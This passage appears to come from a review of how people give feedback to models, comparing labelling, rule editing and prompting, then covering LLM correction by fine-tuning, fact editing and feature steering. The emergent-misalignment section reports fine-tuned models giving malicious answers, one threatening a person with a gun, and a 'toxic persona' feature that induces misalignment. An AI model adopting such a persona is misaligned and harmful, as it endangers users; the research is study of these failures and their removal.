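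This safeguard works only if the data are more reliable than the person. Suppose a doctor changes a tree so that asthma no longer lowers the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. The records haven't changed, so the data part of the loss still favours the old pattern. She can raise the similarity sliders or mark the rule as restricted, but in a topology enhancement CoExplain normally just adds a heavier penalty for changing a restricted rule, because freezing rules completely could lower accuracy too much. The doctor therefore has to check whether the asthma rule has returned in each enhanced tree.

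## Which kind of feedback works best when they are compared?

Chen and colleagues report that editing a decision tree in CoExplain for 3.36 minutes brought a model as close to a given rule as 16.28 minutes of labelling patients would have. How far this result applies to editing and labelling in general depends on whether the comparison was fair to both methods.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its loan officers should label records or edit rules. It could assign officers to the two methods at random, or have every officer try both in random order. If officers chose for themselves, those with the clearest ideas might all choose editing, and any difference in results could then be partly due to the officers rather than the methods.

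The bank also needs a target that doesn't depend on either method. For example, each officer could decide 100 applications before she starts, and the bank could later use them as a test set, counting how often each model's decisions match hers. If the target were a written rule, officers who edit rules could copy it.

When two kinds of feedback are compared, both groups of users should work for the same length of time. Researchers often count actions instead. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of studies on correcting the regions that software marks in images, points out that time and counts are not interchangeable. *SWIRL* (2025) describes a tool that uses rules to summarise warnings from other software. In simulations, the rules first reached 80% agreement with the user after about 11.8 interactions when the feedback was on whole rules, compared with 17.8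 when it was on single warnings. Feedback on rules therefore saves time only if judging a rule takes less than about one and a half times as long as judging a warning.

*HEPHA* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that learns rules from a few labelled images, applies them to the rest and lets people edit them. In a study with 16 people, it labelled images more accurately than a version without rule editing, but people took six minutes longer with it. As the tasks took 13 to 17 minutes, some of the gain in accuracy may come from the extra time.

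Small studies can also miss a real difference. The 2026 review describes one in which two annotators spent equal time either correcting the software's output or annotating images in full. Measurements from the models trained on corrections explained 80% of the variation in the true values, compared with 75% for the models trained on full annotations. The difference was not statistically significant, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether one method is better or they are equally good.

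Ideally, both methods would use the same learning algorithm too. Otherwise the comparison measures the algorithms as well as the feedback.

### Labels, rules and prompts

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) meets most of these conditions. (This is a different Wang from the one who built GAM Changer.) The researchers asked 37 people with no programming experience, mostly undergraduates, to imagine that their YouTube videos about gun control had attracted a flood of comments. Each participant first marked 100 real comments as "keep" or "remove" to set a personal standard. Participants marked 35 for removal on average and often disagreed with each other, so a single filter could not have suited everyone.

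Each participant then built three filters in random order, with 15 minutes for each:

- **Labels:** The participant labelled comments that the software chose by uncertainty sampling. The software trained a naive Bayes classifier on them.
- **Rules:** The participant combined lists of words, for instance to remove comments that contain both an insult and a political term, unless they mention gun rights. A language model suggested similar words.
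- **Prompts:** The participant described unwanted comments in a prompt, a written instruction to a large language model. The model was a version of GPT-4 from November 2023.

The researchers saved each filter every 30 seconds and compared its decisions with the participant's own 100 decisions. Precision and recall here measure how well a filter picks out the comments to remove. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

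| Average difference | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, prompts minus labels | +0.131* | +0.082 | +0.074 |
| Precision, prompts minus rules | +0.031 | −0.016 | −0.023 |
| Recall, prompts minus labels | +0.190* | +0.227* | +0.205* |
| Recall, prompts minus rules | +0.277* | +0.270* | +0.232* |
| F1, prompts minus labels | +0.159* | +0.159* | +0.141* |
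| F1, prompts minus rules | +0.155* | +0.133* | +0.105* |

Prompts had the highest F1 score throughout, mainly because they caught more of the unwanted comments. Rules ended with about 0.10 higher precision than labels did, but the two did not differ significantly in recall or F1.

The three methods nevertheless had similar accuracy after 15 minutes, with averages within half a percentage point of each other. With 35 unwanted comments out of 100, prompts' recall advantage of 0.232 over rules means they caught about eight more. Since accuracy was nearly the same, prompts must also have removed about eight more comments that the participant wanted to keep.

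Whether that is an improvement depends on the person. One participant would rather see some infuriating comments than end up in an echo chamber. Another didn't mind losing good comments, because there were always more to read. Prompts suit the second participant better. Wang and colleagues prefer F1 to accuracy because participants wanted to keep more comments than remove. This is a common choice, but F1 doesn't count the acceptable comments that a filter correctly keeps.

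### Why the filters stopped improving

On average, prompts reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes and 95% of their best recall within seven. After that, participants changed their prompts less and less. With rules, recall rose steadily for the whole 15 minutes, and the F1 gap between prompts and rules shrank by 0.05 in the last ten minutes. At that rate, rules would have matched prompts on F1 after about another 20 minutes, though they might have levelled off first.

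Precision was harder to improve. With both prompts and rules, it levelled off or fell, because participants tended to add new categories of unwanted comments instead of narrowing existing ones. They found narrowing more demanding. With labels, precision rose quickly at first but started so low that it never caught up with the other two methods.

Mistakes were hard to fix in all three tools, for different reasons. In the rule tool, participants could see which word had triggered a removal, but a list of words can't account for context. In the label tool, they couldn't tell which of their labels had caused a mistake. In the prompt tool, they could see which prompt was responsible but often not why. One filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and another let through an unwanted comment even after the participant had copied it into the prompt. Participants also struggled to explain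 differences of degree, such as between calling somebody a fool and attacking them in a way that could do harm.

Some participants therefore started writing prompts that looked like rules, replacing general descriptions with lists of words such as "stupid", "dumb" and "idiots". They hoped that the language model would recognise misspellings but not generalise further. Others added misclassified comments as examples, and four people included more than five. Wang and colleagues found this surprising, but their prompt tool had a template for examples and encouraged people to use it. The word lists are stronger evidence that participants were turning to rules, although those who had already used the rule tool may have got the idea there.

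In the study, the same people used each method for the same amount of time, and the filters were judged against a target that participants had set in advance. However, the test comments were not entirely new to participants, who spent three minutes after building each filter looking at its results on their 100 comments before building the next. The random order spread this advantage across the methods, and order had no significant effect. But participants who remembered a mistake could write a rule or prompt about it, while in the label tool they could only label the comments the software gave them.

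The clock also stopped while the software was computing, so prompts and labels would take somewhat longer in everyday use than in the study.

The biggest problem is that each method used a different algorithm. Participants looked at an average of 133 comments in the label tool, and the naive Bayes classifier had to learn their preferences from about that many examples. GPT-4 could already recognise insults and threats before anyone wrote a prompt. The results therefore show that prompting GPT-4 worked better than training a small classifier, but not that descriptions are better feedback than labels. Giving GPT-4 the participants' labels as examples could have separated the effect of the feedback from that of the algorithm. Newer language models may handle fine distinctions better, but they may also learn more from labels.

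### Twenty labels or sixty words

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) used the same algorithm for two kinds of feedback. They ran two experiments, each with 180 online workers, on the hockey-or-baseball task from the EluciDebug study. In the first experiment, the classifier had learned from 16 emails and was right 76.5% of the time. In the second, it had learned from 200 emails and was right 94.4% of the time.

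The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups that differed in the feedback they gave on 20 emails. The first group gave none, the second confirmed or corrected the classifier's label for each email, and the third named the three most useful words in each email and the sport they indicated. Half of each group also saw highlights on the three words that most influenced the classifier.

Participants did not see an updated classifier during the experiments because the researchers applied the feedback afterwards. They either added the 20 labelled emails to the training set or raised each named word's weight by 20% for the sport it indicated and lowered it by 20% for the other sport.

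| Accuracy on 796 test emails | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| After labels for 20 emails | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| After words for 20 emails | 86.2% | 95.8% |

Feedback on words helped more than labels in both experiments. It removed about 41% of the weak classifier's errors, compared with 30% for labels, and 25% of the strong classifier's errors, compared with 12.5% for labels. Labels probably helped the strong classifier less because 20 new emails add only a tenth to its training set of 200, but more than double the weak classifier's training set of 16.

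This comparison used random assignment, a single algorithm, a target from outside the study and test emails that played no part in training. However, it did not control for time. Both groups worked through 20 emails, but choosing 60 words surely takes longer than confirming or correcting 20 labels. In the EluciDebug study, where both groups had half an hour, labelling produced the better classifier once that classifier could use every word. The difference between the studies illustrates how matching groups by emails instead of minutes can change which method does better.

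Everyone in the experiments also saw the same 20 emails, so a large number of participants shows how much the result varies between people, but not whether another 20 emails would give the same ranking. The researchers also chose the 20% figure for changing a word's weight, and a different figure might have helped more or less.

### How feedback changed people's opinions

Smith-Renner and colleagues mainly studied what people thought of the classifier. With the weak classifier, people who could give feedback were less frustrated and trusted it more than people who couldn't. Highlighting the words that influenced its predictions made people more frustrated and less trusting, because it drew attention to poor reasoning. People had the worst experience when they saw these explanations but couldn't give feedback.

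With the strong classifier, people were less frustrated overall, and neither feedback nor explanations significantly affected their frustration. But people who had to name words without seeing the classifier's own words trusted it less than people who gave no feedback and received no explanation.

Among people who named words, 76% also expected the weak classifier to do better on new emails, compared with 59% of those who gave labels and 47% of those who gave no feedback. When the researchers showed the last group an email that the classifier had got wrong, 53% thought it would now classify that email correctly, although nothing had happened that could change the classifier. Some believed that such programs learn from their mistakes on their own.

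These opinions are a poor guide to which feedback works. People who named words rated the weak classifier's accuracy lower than people who gave no feedback, even though both groups had seen the same classifier. Yet their feedback later improved it the most, which a study measuring only satisfaction or perceived accuracy would have missed.

### Labels from a decision tree

The comparison of CoExplain with labelling involved no human labellers. Chen and colleagues took 460 records from their heart disease task, each with four measurements. The target was the guideline tree from their user study, which also supplied the labels. The researchers used these to continue training a neural network and looked for the point at which it matched the average result of people who had used CoExplain. That took 148 labels:

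148 × 6.6 seconds = 977 seconds, or 16.28 minutes

This target strongly favours editing. People who used CoExplain could copy the guideline, whereas a labeller can only convey it one patient at a time, and the algorithm has to reconstruct it from the labels. One of the two measures also favoured editing, because it was the edit distance to the guideline. The simulation therefore fits a doctor who already has a written rule, but not one who recognises high-risk patients without being able to say how, since she would have no tree to copy.

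The simulation favours labelling because a decision tree never makes careless mistakes or applies its rule inconsistently. But a real labelling tool might use active learning to choose more informative patients, and so need fewer than 148.

The figure of 6.6 seconds is doubtful. Chen and colleagues cite *Estimating Annotation Cost for Active Learning in a Multi-Annotator Environment* by Arora, Nyberg and Rosé (2009), who timed 20 people as they labelled film reviews and highlighted the passages that supported each label. The average was 165 seconds per review. Each person labelled 25 reviews, and 165 divided by 25 is 6.6, so the figure may come from dividing an average that was already per review. At 165 seconds each, 148 labels would take almost seven hours.

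Neither figure is much help in estimating how long it takes to judge a patient from four numbers. Arora and colleagues found that times varied widely between reviews and between people, so there is no standard rate to use. But the exact speed hardly matters here, because finishing 148 labels in 3.36 minutes would mean judging a patient every 1.4 seconds, which is barely enough time to read the numbers.

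The 3.36-minute figure is an average over all three tasks in the user study, not the time for heart disease. It covers only editing, not the time participants needed to learn the tool and read the guideline.

In a fairer test, doctors would first judge a set of patients. Researchers would then randomly assign each doctor to label other patients or edit a tree for the same length of time, and compare each model with that doctor's original judgements.

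### Matching the feedback to the problem

Which kind of feedback works best depends partly on how easily a person can put their preference into words. In interviews after the YouTube study, participants found prompts easiest when they had a clear, general preference, such as removing hate speech. One said he could give the language model ten words out of a thousand and it would infer the rest. Participants found rules easiest for a specific topic. For example, one would use a short list of words to avoid comments about a bombing that had affected her personally.

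When participants only had a feeling about what they disliked, they found labelling easiest. One trusted the algorithm to find a pattern more than she trusted herself to describe it. Participants also rated labelling as less frustrating and less mentally demanding than the other methods. However, Wang and colleagues did not test whether labelling produced better filters for people with vague preferences. Participants had no clear overall favourite, even though prompts had higher F1 scores.

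Rules and prompts work better than labelling when the relevant cases are rare. One participant wanted to remove calls for violence but couldn't find enough of them to label. If such comments make up 1% of the total, a random sample of 133 would contain only one or two on average. A person can write a rule or prompt without any examples, but to test it she would have to collect some specially, because a random sample might not contain any.

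Writing prompts also requires less reading, which matters if the comments are abusive. Participants looked at an average of 53 comments when writing prompts, compared with 127 when writing rules and 133 when labelling.

When labels are scarce, rules can make better use of them. HEPHA can infer a rule from about five labelled images, and in the study by Zhou and colleagues it was faster and more accurate than a neural network trained on people's labels. When labels are plentiful and easy to collect, as in the EluciDebug study, plain labelling can overtake methods that ask for more detailed feedback.

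*Beyond Labels* (2026) describes algorithms that collect data-level feedback by asking a person to rank several items or pick one out. Each answer carries more information than a label but may take longer to give, so the algorithms factor in the time each kind of question requires. They saved time in a test on classifying words by sentiment.

People can also combine methods. HEPHA turns a person's labels into rules that they can edit, so they don't have to write the first rule. Wang and colleagues suggest doing the same with prompts, by having a language model use a few labelled comments to propose a description of what the person seems to dislike. This could help people who recognise unwanted comments but struggle to describe them.

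Plentiful data are a reason to choose labelling only if the data are right. More records from the year the factory closed in district P would strengthen the rule that the loan officer wants to remove. Her objection is easy to state and affects few applicants, so editing the rule suits her.

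## How do people correct the general behaviour of large language models?

The loan officer can delete the clause about district P because she can read the rule that contains it. A large language model has billions of numerical weights instead of readable rules, so people can't correct it this way. Users can steer it with a prompt, as the non-programmers did with their comment filters, but the model itself stays the same. To change the model, people train it on new examples, rewrite some of its weights, or switch off parts of its internal processing.

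### Training examples that reach too far

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a request with the answer the model should give, so the answer serves as a label. Developers also collect preference labels, for which a person compares two answers and marks the better one. Software then trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, usually on this assumption:

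P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

Fine-tuning examples and preference labels don't specify how broadly a model should apply what it learns from them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, which they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of malicious answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.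 The 6% figure is the better estimate of how often the model misbehaved.

The flawed code alone did not cause the change. When Betley and colleagues kept the code but presented it as teaching material, the broad effect disappeared. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain this as a spurious correlation. Every original example combined the task of writing insecure code with the persona of someone hiding the flaws. They describe the model's answers as a mixture of personas:

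P(answer | question) = sum over personas of P(answer | question, persona) × P(persona | question)

An example with invented numbers shows how fine-tuning on narrow data could have a wide effect. Suppose a malicious persona gives harmful answers 80% of the time and other personas never do. If the model adopts the malicious persona for 0.1% of questions, 0.08% of its answers are harmful. If fine-tuning only on examples of bad code raises that share to 25% for questions on every subject, 20% of its answers are harmful. A person who checked the 6,000 examples one at a time would see bad code but no sign of harmful answers on other subjects.

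The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 12 open models, training each on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Only two, each with over 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both of two runs. They asked one of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed it. In its completion, it ended the friendship after training on secure code but threatened the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

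Training a model on bad advice can make it broadly misaligned, as training on bad code can. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found this effect after training GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law or car maintenance, and also after reinforcement learning in which a language model rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number per answer, like the score from a reward model, so the effects of preference training could in principle spread in the same way. However, the researchers deliberately set the grader to reward errors, which people giving ordinary preference labels don't do. Training on natural, human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent.

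Misalignment rates from different papers are hard to compare. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% after fine-tuning on narrow medical, financial and sports data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on an equal mix of similar data and ordinary chat, and only one showed a significant effect, at 18%. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tested eight models and 13 datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). They point out that rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for a bad answer, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

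Fine-tuning on more data can also correct misalignment. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, because their models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment appeared. But they counted a model as safe if it was not significantly worse than its counterpart trained on secure code. That test could miss a small increase in harmful answers, especially since they scored only 720 answers per model.

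### Rewriting one fact

A developer who wants to correct a single fact can try to change only the weights that store it. The best-known method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Suppose a model gives the wrong team for the footballer Lionel Messi. ROME treats one weight matrix W in the network as a memory that turns a key into a value. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, the edit has three steps:

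1. The software records the key k*, the list of numbers that enters the matrix when the model reads the end of the name "Messi".
2. It uses gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model name the new team.
3. It adds a matrix Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k* is approximately v*.

Δ is the product of one column of numbers and one row, which is what "rank-one" means. The simplest choice that works is

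Δ = (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

ROME uses a more careful version that accounts for the keys that occur in ordinary text, but the simple version shows where side effects come from. For any other key k, the edit changes the output by (v* − Wk*) multiplied by the overlap between k and k*, which is k*ᵀk / k*ᵀk*. A fact whose key has an overlap of 0.6 therefore receives 60% of the change, even if it is unrelated to Messi. The edit also leaves facts with no overlap unchanged, including any that logically should change.

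Editing one fact should also change some related facts. If Messi moves to another team, the league he plays in and his country of residence may change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these consequences ripple effects. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that an edit spreads to facts that the model stores in similar parameters, even when they are logically unrelated or contradictory. A model may also store related facts separately. For example, ROME needs one edit for "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and another for "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle".

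Edited models do particularly badly on questions that combine two facts, such as which country Messi's new team plays in, according to *RIPPLECOT* (2024). *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes a remedy that writes the fact into several layers. It raised accuracy on such questions by 15.5 percentage points, from about 16% to about 32%. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) also reports that several methods had high success on the edited fact but much lower success on reasoning that uses it.

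Even for the edited fact itself, measured success depends on the test. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 ordinary questions and used six methods to correct a model's wrong answers. Such methods had succeeded about 96% of the time on older tests, but on the new test they averaged 38.5% for Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023.

Two features of the older tests account for most of the gap. They used teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct preceding words of the answer before it predicts each new one, even if its own predictions were wrong. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. With that cut-off, ROME's success rate on the newer Llama-3-8b was 95.4%. When the model had to stop by itself, the rate was 47.8%, because it often repeated the answer or added something irrelevant or false. Part of the decline is therefore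 a failure to stop generating text, which is less serious than a failure to learn the fact.

Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 corrections to the same model, one after another. These are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat:

| Method | Success when each edit starts from the original model | Success after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M, a restricted form of fine-tuning | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
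| ROME | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT, an extension of ROME | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND, which uses a second network to predict the edit | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE, which adds a memory module | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE, which also adds a memory module | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |

The paper's text reports that, after 1,000 edits, all methods except FT-M have an average success rate of 9.3% across three models. However, the paper's table shows that this average includes FT-M, and that the average without it is about 3%. FT-M keeps many of its corrections but disrupts most of the model's other answers. GRACE preserves the other answers but corrects almost nothing.

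Fact editing changes the model's weights, so it is a form of model-level feedback, but it works case by case. Each correction is local, and later corrections can undo earlier ones.

### Turning features up and down

To correct something broader than a fact, a person needs a part of the model that stands for something broader. Individual neurons rarely do, because the same neuron responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, as a sum:

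x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model. Each v is a direction that ideally corresponds to one concept, and f is how strongly that concept is present. "Sparse" means that nearly all the f values are zero for any given text. The term b is a constant, and ε is the part of x that the sum doesn't capture. These directions are also called features, although they come from inside the model and not from a column in its data. To find out what a feature represents, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most.

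Steering adds a multiple of one direction to the model's activations as the model generates text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning. For each of four test settings, it uses 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tries to make two small Gemma models work each concept into their answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rates every answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that mentions the bridge but ignores the instruction gets zero.

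| Method | Average score, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains few weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from labelled examples | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

Poor labels explain part of the autoencoder's low score. A program named the features automatically, and Wu and colleagues say its descriptions tend to pick up particular words and miss abstract ideas. Steering with a wrongly labelled feature adds the wrong concept. But choosing the feature that best detected each concept in labelled examples didn't help, with a score of 0.157. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled data to select and name features, which brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark. That is a large improvement,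 though LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison.

Steering a model with its features can work well when researchers choose the features for their effects. Wang and colleagues searched 2.1 million features of GPT-4o for the cause of emergent misalignment. They picked the 1,000 that had become most active after fine-tuning on bad advice, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that changed its behaviour most. Turning up one of these, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same in four open models. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour.

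AxBench mostly concerns adding a subject to an answer, which a prompt can do in a few words. A prompt may be less reliable for removing a bad reason for a decision, because the user has to know what that reason is.

### SHIFT: a person removes the irrelevant features

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) presents the closest counterpart to deleting a clause, a method called SHIFT. It lets a person inspect the features behind a classifier's decisions and remove the ones that should not affect them.

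They tested it on short biographies, with the task of telling professors from nurses. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Relabelling or reweighting these records could not have separated gender from profession, because the set contained no male nurses or female professors. The classifier was a simple linear model that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. SHIFT has four steps:

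1. Software estimates how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy and keeps those with a large effect.
2. A person looks at each remaining feature and decides whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Software sets the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If the removal has also harmed the classifier, software trains it further on the same data.

For the first step, the effect of a feature with activation a on a loss m is

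effect = m(with a set to 0) − m(as it is)

Computing this separately for every feature would take too long, so the software approximates it from the gradient of the loss. This left 67 features. The researchers read passages that activated each one, along with the words whose probability it changed most, and judged 55 irrelevant. One of the 55 promoted language associated with women.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

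| Accuracy (%) | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After removing 55 features by hand | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen by software that had gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means that gender no longer helps to predict the answer. The edited classifier came close to 50% without any examples of male nurses or female professors. The last step trained it further on the old records, in which gender still matched profession perfectly. Further training might restore the bank's deleted clause, but here it didn't restore the link between gender and profession, presumably because the removed features stayed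 at zero.

Choosing features by human judgement worked as well for classifying profession as choosing them with gender labels, and better for the worst group. However, Marks and colleagues, who had designed the test, made the judgements themselves and knew that the unwanted signal was gender. They intend SHIFT for cases where nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance. Somebody new to the task might not have recognised all 55 features, or might have removed useful ones.

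SHIFT also depends on the quality of the autoencoder. When the researchers tried the same procedure with ordinary neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and abandoned the attempt. The autoencoders themselves left 1 to 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and an unwanted signal could remain in that part.

Later work has mostly replaced the person with automatic methods. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) extends SHIFT to the larger Gemma-2-2B, with a language model as the judge of each feature. Scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81, so the judge made little difference to which autoencoders did best. But software had already used information about the unwanted signal to select features, which left the judge less to decide. *SAEBench* (2025) turns SHIFT into an automatic benchmark and selects features with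 a small classifier that predicts the unwanted signal. This makes autoencoders easy to compare, but it requires labels for the unwanted signal, which SHIFT was supposed to find without labels.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports that specialised autoencoders raised accuracy for the worst group from 76.0% to 88.5%, before further training. The comparison with the ordinary autoencoder looks unfair. The ordinary autoencoder's figures are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, who selected features by hand, whereas software selected the specialised autoencoder's features using the balanced data. The improvement may come from the selection as much as from the autoencoder.

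### Removing a concept during training

A developer can also block a feature while the model learns. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed this method, concept ablation fine-tuning. A person first identifies directions that represent unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, the software removes each direction v, scaled to length one, from the activations h:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

If a model can't use a malicious persona while it learns to write code, training is less likely to strengthen that persona. Schreiber and Goldstein report that blocking the persona during training reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models, with 24 and 32 billion parameters. They note that the method requires a sparse autoencoder for each model and people to interpret its features.

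The timing of feature removal seems to matter. In an experiment described in *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), switching off four features in a trained model left an unwanted behaviour at 88%, while switching features off during training reduced it to 0%. The paper suggests that the trained model had spread the behaviour over many features. That would fit with SHIFT, where removing features after training worked but involved 55 of the 67 most influential ones. The comparison comes from one small experiment by a single researcher, so it isn't conclusive.

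Blocking can also become less effective over time. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that discouraging a fixed set of features during fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six subject areas, but the misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers. Similarly, the image classifiers trained with penalties on their explanations switched from one shortcut to another.

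Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that concept ablation requires a person to know which concept to look for, and that removing a concept entirely may harm the model if it also has legitimate uses. Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once to find the main direction in which each weight matrix changes. They assume that these directions reflect the spurious pattern, so they discard the fine-tuned model and fine-tune the original again, subtracting the directions from every update. The model keeps what it already knew about the concept but can't learn to rely on it more. In a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on insecure code, GRASP removed all measured misalignment and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. In a much smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold.

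GRASP doesn't require anyone to name the concept, which helps when the problem is unexpected. But naming the concept would also give people a chance to object that the main direction is what they wanted the model to learn. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that people inspect the direction before removing it.

An example from medicine shows why that judgement is hard to automate. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) introduces CAST, which was developed to predict deaths after intensive care. CAST removes features that reflect the format of hospital notes, such as templates and separators, and uses a language model to decide which features are clinically relevant. The language model may well recognise that a separator is irrelevant, but it would accept a feature for asthma as relevant even if the prediction model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.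 To find that error, someone has to check whether each feature raises or lowers the predicted risk as it should.

### How much of this did people do?

| Work | People's part | Automated part |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, Marks and colleagues | The researchers judged 67 features | Finding the features, removing them, further training |
| AxBench, Wu and colleagues | None in naming features or scoring answers | Naming features, writing prompts, steering, scoring |
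| Persona features, Wang and colleagues | The researchers helped to interpret ten features and checked samples of answers | Ranking and steering features, scoring |
| Concept ablation, Casademunt and colleagues | People interpreted features for each model | Removing them during training |
| CAST, Mu and Chen | None in judging features | A language model judged which features were relevant |

Where people took part, they were researchers or helpers preparing an experiment. No study of language models yet seems to match CoExplain, in which ordinary participants edited a model and the researchers measured how the edited model behaved.

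Two recent studies come closer. *ConceptViz* (2025) presents a visual tool for finding and steering a model's features. Its study with 12 computer science students assessed whether the tool was usable and helped them understand the features, not whether they could improve a model with it. *DimSteer* (2026) gave 16 people a writing task and two ways to revise a draft, by typing instructions or by moving sliders that steer the model along dimensions such as style. Unlike the tools in the YouTube study, both versions used the same language model, Qwen3.5-4B. But the sliders change one draft at a time, so making a text more formal does not correct how the model writes for anyone else.
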